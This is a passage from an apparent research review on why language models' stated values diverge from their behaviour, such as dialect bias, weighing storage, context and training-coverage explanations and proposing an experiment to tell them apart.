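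The researchers then tried to fix the mismatch. Rewriting GPT-4o's immediate replies, up to two times each, raised the score from 0.45 to 0.58, while rewriting only its reasoning raised it from 0.43 to 0.44. This suggests that values are mostly lost when the model turns its reasoning into a reply. The same labelling system guided the rewriting and scored the results, which probably inflated the gains. But human judges who didn't know which version was which also preferred the rewritten replies about two thirds of the time.

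### Three explanations of the gap

Some researchers think the brain stores explicit and implicit knowledge in separate systems. If models stored the values they state separately from the values that guide their behaviour, training that changed their statements should not change their behaviour. The comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 fits this prediction, but the 27-point increase in *Aligned but Blind* does not. If reasoning draws on the stated values, it should also bring all of a model's associations closer to its stated views, but the associations with "cause" and "restore" didn't change.

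Others think that people have a single system, in which explicit knowledge restates implicit knowledge once it is stable enough. The equivalent for a model is a single store of knowledge, with the context affecting what the model draws from it. Changing the context should then narrow the gap without further training, as racial names did for the aligned model and reasoning did for Claude. But this explanation is compatible with almost any result. Naming the dialect made Kondapally and colleagues' models more biased, and the opposite result would have fit equally well. To test the explanation, researchers would have to specify in advance which changes of context should narrow the gap.

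The gap may also exist because post-training covered little besides direct questions. Hofmann and colleagues favour a version of this explanation, because developers filter out and train against open racism but do nothing about prejudice towards a dialect. If the explanation is right, training on an indirect task should help with that task and similar ones, but not much with others. Kondapally and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to give both versions of a tweet the same ratings. This reduced the average difference when the model rated tweets separately, but not consistently when it compared them side by side. Claude 4's safety training in chats fits the same pattern, since it carried over poorly to tasks with tools.

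Post-training can also teach the prejudice, so lack of coverage may not be the whole problem. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes earlier work in which reward models often gave lower scores to text in African American English. A model trained on such scores would learn to avoid the dialect even if its developers only meant to make it more helpful.

The coverage and context explanations are compatible, since training could determine which contexts lead a model to apply a norm. Together they fit the evidence better than two separate stores do. They also suggest that the division between instruction and exposure is the wrong one, because whether training resembled the situation seems to matter more than whether it stated a principle. The human feedback that improved GPT-3.5's statements about African Americans used ratings rather than stated rules, while Li and colleagues' documents,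 which did state rules and reasons, changed what models did as email agents.

An experiment could distinguish between the three explanations by training copies of one model on the norm that sex should not determine someone's role. One copy would train only on direct questions about the norm, and another only on word lists. If models store stated principles and behaviour separately, the first copy should improve only in what it says and the second only in what it does, however many examples they get. If coverage explains the disagreement, the second copy should also improve at assigning workshops, a similar task, but less at a less similar one, such as writing references for job applicants. If the context determines which values a model applies, the first copy should assign workshops fairly once the prompt mentions the norm.
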